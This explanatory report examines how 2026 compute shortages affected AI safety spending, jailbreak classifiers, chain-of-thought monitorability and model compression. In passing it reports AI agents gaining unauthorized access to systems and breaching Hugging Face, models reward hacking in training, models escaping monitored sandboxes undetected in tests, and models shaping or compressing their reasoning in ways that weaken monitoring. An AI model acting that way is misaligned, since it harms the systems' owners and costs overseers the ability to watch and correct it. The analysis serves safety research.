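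That doesn't make the original plan careless. Lennart Heim, the compute researcher cited earlier on distributed training, told Scientific American that developers want to build exactly as much capacity as they need but can't forecast how much that will be. If Anthropic had bought enough for 80-fold growth and seen only tenfold growth, about seven-eighths of its capacity would have been idle. An executive at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and had an interest in criticizing it, nevertheless called its failure to secure more compute a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo reported by CNBC.

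Once demand had exceeded the plan, physical shortages made it hard to catch up. Heim mentioned that the chipmaker TSMC and gas turbine manufacturers were slow to expand. He was most definite about memory, saying that there wasn't enough and that the few companies able to build the special factories for it were fully booked.

While Anthropic was short of compute, SpaceX could spare a lot of it. SpaceX was willing to rent its competitor all of Colossus 1, a data center with power, chips and cooling. Gergely estimates that the site made up about 45% of SpaceX's current AI capacity and suggests that some of it may have been idle because relatively few people used xAI's Grok models. SpaceX may instead have decided that the rent was worth more than its own use of the chips.

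Electricity mattered mostly because waiting for it delayed new data centers. xAI had Colossus 1 to rent partly because it had installed its own turbines instead of waiting for the grid. If new data centers could get power in months, a company that underestimated its demand could correct the mistake much sooner, provided it could also get the chips. In their public explanations, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identified electricity as the input that ran out first.

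Electricity limits probably weren't why OpenAI's executives refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, either. The power available to OpenAI's fleet tripled during 2024, and they still turned the team down. OpenAI's total compute was finite, but the executives chose how to divide it.

### Where the compute goes

A company short of compute for its customers can also take some from its own research. Epoch AI has estimated how much several developers spend on compute for each, using press reports for the American companies and stock market filings for the Chinese ones. Its OpenAI figures cover 2024, and its figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai cover all or part of 2025. The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which uses slightly different periods for the two Chinese companies.

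| Developer | Research and development compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two | Final training runs' share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 10% |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Not estimated |
| MiniMax | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 23% |
| Z.ai | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12% |

Most of the money went to research and development, and only a small part of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest includes safety research, but none of these estimates lists it separately.

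Based on the OpenAI figures, giving Superalignment 1–2% of the company's compute throughout 2024 would have cost about $70 million to $140 million. The full 20% would have cost nearly $1.4 billion, almost three times the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs. This helps explain why executives resisted the pledge, though they could have worked out its cost before making it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a rare figure for the share of compute used for safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of research and development compute from July 13 to 20. AI-driven research and development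 took about 12%.

If Anthropic still divided its compute as it had divided its spending in 2025, that 6% would be about 3.6% of its total compute. This is higher than the 1–2% reported for Superalignment, but the two figures aren't really comparable because Anthropic counted safety work across its research, while the OpenAI figure covers one team.

By the same numbers, moving all of Anthropic's safety research computing to inference would have raised inference capacity by about 9%, when revenue had more than tripled in a few months. Moving all research and development computing would have raised capacity only 2.5-fold. These estimates are rough because a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of computing everywhere, but safety research used too little of the total for cutting it to have solved the shortage. The shortage was also worst at peak hours, and safety experiments could run at night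 instead.

No company has regularly published figures showing how much of its compute goes to safety, so outsiders can't tell whether that share fell in March or April. Publication counts are a poor substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic. The data end in 2025, before the shortage, and the number of posts doesn't show how much compute the research used. Anthropic's falling share might mean only that its product teams had started to write more.

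### Safety work during the shortage

While Anthropic was limiting customers' use of Claude, it moved staff into security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in early April and temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

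That month Anthropic also stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it uses to train models. It had been producing them faster than its staff could check them. Some of the tasks let models earn rewards by cheating, which Anthropic has found can lead to worse behavior elsewhere. During the freeze, which lasted roughly a month, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments and allowed them back only after repairs. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos because the model showed signs of cheating.

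This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic did not cut safety first, but it has limits. Some of the 150 engineers worked on reliability, which helps an overloaded company keep its customers, rather than on safety. Anthropic published the account after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, when it had good reason to emphasize its precautions. It also admitted that the spring effort had missed evaluations run by outside organizations, where those incidents took place. The account covers people and time, but not how much compute the safety teams received.

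Some safety projects did lose resources to others. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, records that in May the company postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30 so that it could spend the resources on broader security improvements first. In October it retired a goal on checking that its models follow their written principles, and said that it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It stopped one routine check of training data because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. It also finished, ahead of schedule, an automated system for attacking its own safeguards. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these changes to a lack of compute.

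Safety work at OpenAI started to take more compute later in the year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company paused some frontier training in August and said new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute. Wherever it applies, that overhead reduces the output from a given amount of compute by about a sixth. The 20% in the Superalignment pledge is a separate figure, a share of a fixed amount. OpenAI also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

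These steps came amid disclosures that OpenAI's agents had acted without authorization, including by breaching systems at the AI company Hugging Face. So OpenAI accepted a large overhead while compute was still valuable, but only after these incidents.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3 criticizing the company's approach. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving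 its safety measures.

Robinson's complaint is about time and culture, which more electricity wouldn't fix. A company with twice as many chips might even launch models more often and give its testers less time to test each one.

Other departures are harder to connect to resources. BISI's *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* reports that Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on February 9. That was before any of the reductions in the table. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Losing experienced staff can weaken safety work even if its compute budget stays the same.

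### Was safety cut first?

By most accounts, Superalignment never had the compute it was promised, so it seems to have had little to lose when computing ran short. Its history still fits the prediction that a company will cut back on open-ended research before work its products depend on. But company politics probably mattered too, since most of Kahn's sources said that refusals of the team's compute requests became more of a problem after Sutskever lost his influence.

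During the 2026 computing shortage, Anthropic's customers lost computing time and OpenAI gave up a product. Neither company is known to have reduced safety compute because of the shortage, and both put more effort into some kinds of safety work that year.

That evidence is somewhat biased in the companies' favor, because customers notice cuts to their service much sooner than the public learns of cuts inside a research department. Claude users posted screenshots of their limits almost immediately. Superalignment's shortage of compute took ten months to become public, and a specific percentage took almost three years to appear. If Anthropic or OpenAI had quietly refused its safety researchers' requests in March 2026, outsiders might not know yet.

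Anthropic's snapshot covers a week in July, two months after Colossus 1 eased the shortage. A figure for March would be much more useful, especially next to one from before demand surged. The company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures like this one. If the evaluators publish safety's share of compute every month, readers will be able to see whether it falls during the next shortage.

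## How Anthropic's misuse classifiers became cheap

A developer that is short of compute can sometimes keep a safeguard by redesigning it to use less. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, runtime safeguards meant to stop people from using Claude to make weapons. The version it described in early 2025 added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with about 1% for the version it described a year later.

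### What the classifiers look for

The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained to recognize requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude's training makes it refuse most such requests, but a jailbreak can get around that. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, because a person without expertise would need detailed help with many steps to build such a weapon.

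Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in the paper of the same name that a language model then writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Software translates and rewords these examples, and the classifiers train on the results and a separate set of harmless requests. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can rewrite the list and generate new examples.

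In the 2025 version, one classifier read each request and another read the answer as Claude wrote it. If the answer became dangerous, the system could stop it partway.

### What the 2025 version cost

Sharma and colleagues built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant change.

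Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers required 23.7% extra compute. They based this on the prices Anthropic charges per token, so it is only a rough guide to electricity use. The average request in their sample had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so most of the classifiers' work was processing long inputs that Claude had to process anyway.

The best-known test of the classifiers used a much stricter prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a usable product. In a public demo in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model, and one team found a universal jailbreak.

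### Reusing the model's own work

As Claude processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds them up to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Anthropic averages the scores of neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off the probe.

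The probe needs almost no computation of its own because it reuses work the model has already done. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate checker with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

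Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a probe could match a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much. They hadn't yet tested either method against people trying to beat it.

### Checking closely only when necessary

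The other main saving comes from using two checks. A cheap one screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The average cost per exchange is:

$$c = c_1 + f \times c_2$$

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first check, *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of the second, and *f* the share of exchanges that the first check escalates.

Suppose the second check uses 1 unit of compute. Anthropic's earlier two-stage design screened traffic with a small language model, which used about a third of a unit, and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second check. On average, it used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final design replaced the small model with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalated about 5.5%. It used about 0.055 units on average, or an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

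Escalating less wouldn't have achieved this without the probe, because running the small language model on all traffic would have used 0.33 units even if it had escalated nothing.

The first check can produce many false alarms without much harm because a flagged exchange gets a closer look instead of a refusal. Misses are more serious because the larger classifier never runs on exchanges the first check lets through. When it does run, Anthropic combines its score with the probe's, weighting the two nearly equally. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combined score is more accurate than either alone.

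### From 24% to 1%

Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier designs. The table shows extra compute as an index, with the oldest design at 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Extra compute | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
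| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic first had its classifier read the request and answer together, which raised compute by half but cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half. Ordinary technical progress, in the form of a newer classifier model and more efficient software, then reduced compute from 150% of the original level to about 50%. The small screening model brought it down to 27.8%.

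Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more compute to run. The drop from 100 to 3.5 is a fairer measure of the improvement. Reducing the original 23.7% by the same proportion gives 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure.

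Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The improvement is smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third.

The final system seems to protect at least as well as the older design, but it's hard to say how much better. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four such vulnerabilities, so luck could explain part of the difference. With substantial effort, experts outside the bounty program had found universal jailbreaks for the design with the small screening model.

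### How much output the savings recover

With a fixed power supply, an overhead *o* costs a developer *o*/(1 + *o*) of its output. For the two versions of the classifiers:

$$\frac{0.237}{1.237} \approx 19.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 1.0\%$$

If the 100 MW site with 47,000 Blackwell chips ran only inference, the 2025 classifiers would use the equivalent of about 9,000 chips and the 2026 classifiers about 470. Switching to the 2026 version would let the site produce 22% more answers from the same power. Chip efficiency improves at 40% a year, which takes about seven months to deliver the same gain.

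The lower overhead also makes the safeguard less tempting to remove. During its compute shortage in spring 2026, Anthropic could have served about 24% more requests by dropping a safeguard with a 24% overhead, but only about 1% more by dropping one with a 1% overhead.

### Google, OpenAI and newer Claude models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about cost at Google, using probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The paper notes that using a model as capable as the one being guarded to check every exchange could double the cost. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything and gave a slightly lower error rate, though the difference in error rates was within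 the margin of error.

Google now uses such probes in Gemini, but they still miss many attacks. On one set of automatically generated attacks, the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further testing missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Their overall error score partly hides these misses because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

OpenAI has used much more compute for some of its checks, in which a reasoning model compares content with OpenAI's written safety policies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this kind of reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which is equivalent to adding about 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what the reasoning model reviews. It often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then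 adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

The safeguards on Anthropic's 2026 models have other drawbacks. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June, and usually sends blocked requests to a less capable model. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

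The caution also inconvenienced users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and retrained classifier later cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Across all subjects, more than 95% of early Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model, according to launch figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. None of these announcements gives the amount of compute the classifiers use, so it's unclear whether the 1% figure still holds.

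### Does cost pressure threaten safeguards or improve them?

Cunningham and colleagues write that compute overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 version. OpenAI similarly finds its reasoning model too slow and compute-intensive to run on all content. A safeguard that needs a lot of compute may therefore cover only some models or some traffic, even if the developer never formally drops it.

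The same pressure gave Anthropic's engineers a reason to find something better, and they cut the extra compute by a factor of almost 29 in about a year. But Anthropic also had a reason to keep the classifiers, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety commitments, allows it to release increasingly dangerous models only with adequate safeguards. A developer without such a commitment could respond to a 24% overhead by dropping the safeguard. Cost pressure is most likely to produce cheaper safeguards when something else prevents the developer from abandoning them.

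Governments can also apply that pressure. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and the closely related Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything the bypass had exposed, but it still had to suspend both models for all users. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year, which is a bigger loss than a 1% overhead for a model that sells steadily.

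Nothing suggests that an electricity shortage prompted the redesign. Both papers on Constitutional Classifiers address the cost of compute and wrongful refusals, and the later one came out before Anthropic's 2026 shortage. A power limit would create the same incentive to use less compute, but a sudden limit might not leave a year for research. Until it had a more efficient classifier, the developer would have to accept the output lost to running the existing one, protect less of its traffic, or run no classifier at all.

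The savings also have to cover the cost of the research. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the system. This probably cost much less than a company of Anthropic's size could save. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If the classifiers had covered all of it, the 2025 version would have accounted for about $520 million of that total, and the 2026 version about $27 million. Z.ai spent much less on inference and would have saved less than $2 million by using the newer version. A small developer might not find it worthwhile to invent such a system, but it could copy the published methods.

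Anthropic's classifiers may also be an unusually favorable example. Their improvement is easy to track because Anthropic twice published how much compute they used, and a company has more reason to publish an improvement than a failure. If a safeguard kept using too much compute and its developer quietly dropped it, there would probably be no such record.

The classifiers in the two papers also cover only a small part of AI safety. They screen for weapons, and each new subject needs its own rules, training examples and tests. Anthropic explains that even the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 leave out fraud and scams. If a developer needed ten safeguards that each added 1% to its computing needs, it would lose about 9% of its output.

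Some of those safeguards may be much harder to run with little compute. Two-stage checking saves so much compute here because the probe can quickly clear almost 95% of traffic. An agent that misuses its access may take many steps that each look harmless, so a monitor might have to examine far more of its work closely. If the first check had to escalate half of the traffic, the system would still use at least half as much compute as running the larger checker on all of it. The safety monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 had an overhead of about 20%.

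## Whether cheaper reasoning and compressed models lose safety

Anthropic's probes reuse numbers that Claude has already computed, so they leave the model unchanged. Developers can save much more energy by changing the model so that it writes less before it answers or stores its parameters in fewer bits, but either change might make it less safe. Shorter reasoning gives people less text to check for signs that a model is about to do something harmful, and compression might weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

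### Why reasoning text costs energy

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text in which it works through a problem, before it writes its answer. It produces this text one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. With *N* active parameters, *T*<sub>r</sub> reasoning tokens and *T*<sub>a</sub> answer tokens, the computation for the output is roughly:

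$$C \approx 2N\,(T_r + T_a)$$

Generating 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer takes almost 18 times as much computation as generating the answer alone. The chips also have to read the key-value cache for every new token, and the cache grows as the text gets longer.

Halving that reasoning would let a site with a fixed power supply produce about 90% more answers, while replacing Anthropic's 2025 classifiers with the 2026 version would let it produce only 22% more. A developer short of power therefore has a much stronger reason to shorten reasoning than to drop a typical runtime safeguard.

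The simplest way to shorten reasoning is an effort setting, like the Claude Code default that Anthropic lowered in spring 2026. Developers can also penalize length during reinforcement learning. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model writes *T* tokens, its reward could be:

$$R = r - \lambda T$$

Here *λ* is the penalty for each token. Suppose the model could raise its chance of being right from 90% to 94% by using 2,000 more tokens to check its work. If *λ* is 0.00001, the check adds a penalty of 0.02 and an expected gain of 0.04, so training encourages it. If *λ* is 0.00003, the added penalty is 0.06, so training discourages it. Each token carries the same penalty whether it is part of needless repetition or a sentence explaining why the model chose a risky action, so training may remove both.

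### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Some model designs do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out as text. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used one of these designs, the looped transformer, in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed this, but Raschka, a specialist in model architectures, thinks it's highly likely.

Raschka explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers, which passes through 22 blocks of parameters. A conventional model would then choose the next token, but Nanbeige first runs the numbers through all 22 blocks again. A conventional model can also do a second round of work, but only by generating text and using it as input, whereas a looped model's second pass produces no text.

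Looping mainly saves memory. Nanbeige stores the parameters of 22 blocks and runs them twice, in place of 44 separate blocks, but each pass needs as much computation and cache as it would with separate blocks. Sharing one cache between the two passes halved the cache's size but made the model worse.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing. Savings like that must come from something other than reusing the blocks. A looped model might learn more from the same training, or let easy tokens leave the loop early. In one design Raschka describes, a small router sets how many passes each token gets. The ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size tested, but the routed design matched or beat it at larger sizes. A fixed loop like Nanbeige's therefore suits a developer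 short of memory more than one short of power.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and Astra does. Latent reasoning could eliminate the chain of thought entirely, because it feeds the model's internal numbers into its next step in place of a written token. Experts consulted for *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

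After The Information's report, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. But according to Kahn, several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

### What people can learn from the text

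A model's actions often don't reveal its intentions. If it does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, it may lack the ability or may have failed on purpose, and its reasoning text can help evaluators tell which. The text also helps investigators after something has gone wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

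A model's written reasoning is informative because the model needs it to solve hard tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that this reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation once a task is hard enough. An easy task doesn't require the model to write anything, but a model that can't solve a problem in one step has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and current models mostly store them in words.

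This was the background to a joint warning in July 2025 by about 40 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, argued that reading a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior was a promising safety method, though it would miss some cases. It also warned that the opportunity to do this might be fragile, and asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice has them file this information with the EU's AI Office.

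The benefit of seeing a model's reasoning varies between models. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, which tests AI models, letting a monitor see GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of hidden side tasks it caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and its monitors already caught Claude very often without them.

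### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, tries to infer something about what the first model did. Some evaluations plant a hint and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

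The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, or TPR) with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate, or TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = TPR \times TNR$$

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

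OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors with access only to actions and answers. OpenAI examined two large training runs and found that reinforcement learning didn't reduce monitorability much, but warned that much larger runs might. It also listed limits on reasoning length as one way training could make models harder to monitor.

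To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of 100. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning in math, science and coding, ran each at several effort settings, and compared models that reached the same level of ability. A developer could often get similar ability and reasoning that was easier to monitor by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large one at low effort. One likely explanation is that a large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

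The smaller model needs more computation in total, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". In a hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion active parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 7,000. The smaller model uses 40% more computation, so with a fixed power supply the developer would get 29% fewer answers. If the developer has already decided to use the extra computation, choosing the smaller model would instead mean giving up a little ability. The large model would give slightly better results by reasoning for longer, but it would be harder to monitor.

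A power shortage could therefore give developers reason to run a large model that writes little, while a memory shortage could favor a small model that writes a lot, as long as the cache for the longer text fits in memory.

OpenAI's result on size is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. It measured ability only on math, science and coding, which the training had also covered. It also left waiting time out of the comparison, which matters to customers because 7,000 tokens can take much longer to write than 1,000, even on a faster model.

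### GPT-6 Astra writes less

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 42.4% of the time on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using "substantially fewer output tokens". If each token takes about as much computing as before, Astra used less energy than Sol on this benchmark.

But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from Sol's. Most of the gap comes from shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and Astra more often writes almost nothing. The gap is especially wide at medium effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol did. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed at longer lengths in three environments but remained in two others,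 including one that tests for destructive actions. Longer reasoning would therefore recover much of the loss, but not all of it.

AISI tested how hard a math problem each model could solve without writing out any reasoning, rating difficulty by how long a person would need. It estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI later gave figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models can now solve many problems without the written reasoning they used to need.

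AISI also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's. People could generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of AISI's samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This makes Astra's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for its own purposes. In both models, this control weakened as the reasoning got longer, so longer reasoning seems more trustworthy in this respect too.

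Monitoring a model's actions can make up for some of the loss. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. Results from December, described by 凤凰网, are less encouraging. AISI had models try to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

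OpenAI released Astra anyway because, in tests, the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. That is a reasonable argument, since a well-behaved model needs less monitoring. But readable reasoning is one of the main things that helps people judge whether good behavior in tests is genuine.

### Is saving energy the cause?

OpenAI hasn't said that it shortened Astra's reasoning to save compute, and several findings suggest that the reasoning would have become less readable anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without written reasoning when their base model, the version before reinforcement learning, is better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence for the same pattern. Every frontier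 developer tries to improve its base models, whether or not it is short of power. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Some architectural changes also increased what models could do without text in OpenAI's study, so looping may have contributed. But according to Raschka, Pachocki said the longest chain of computation behind a token in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That leaves limited room for hidden steps, so looping probably doesn't explain most of the almost ninefold increase in AISI's measure.

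Cost still affects how developers address the problem. Longer reasoning and smaller models both help, but both use more electricity. OpenAI has chosen to increase monitoring. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it now checks all of Astra's tool-using traffic for misaligned behavior, at "significant compute cost". This monitoring therefore offsets some of the savings from Astra's shorter outputs.

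Other remedies may need less energy. In its 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the new reasoning to the monitor. This helped the monitor most when the models had answered with low reasoning effort. A developer could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, much as Anthropic runs its larger classifier only on exchanges that its probe flags.

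Training might also restore readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because of compression, and monitorability improved in all three. A developer would run this training once, while longer reasoning uses more energy with every request. No one has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model, and the training would have to avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that only looks informative.

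### Compressing the model

Developers can also save energy by making a finished model smaller. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need by three-quarters and reduces the energy chips use to move them. Pruning removes parameters that seem to matter little. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

Safety training could be more fragile than general ability. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This may change the parameters only slightly, so rounding them to compress the model could erase some of the change. Ordinary tests of math or coding might not show the damage.

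The evidence on quantization is mixed. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and resistance to attack. Models stored in 4 bits did about as well as the originals, and moderate quantization even improved some scores, but 3-bit quantization significantly reduced trustworthiness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that common quantization methods could weaken safety. The results also depended on the calibration data, the sample text that some methods use to decide how to round. A small amount of extra training, guided by the original model, restored the quantized models' safety to about its level before quantization.

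A developer therefore can't assume that the original model's safety results still apply to a 4-bit version, though that version isn't necessarily unsafe. Testing the compressed version costs much less than training the model did.

Pruning did more damage in Hong and colleagues' tests, where removing half of the parameters significantly reduced trustworthiness. But Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning made some models more resistant to jailbreaks without retraining, and that models that were already safer benefited more. The amount removed seems to matter a great deal. Pruning also cuts energy use by less than it cuts the parameter count, because chips often can't skip zeros that are scattered at random.

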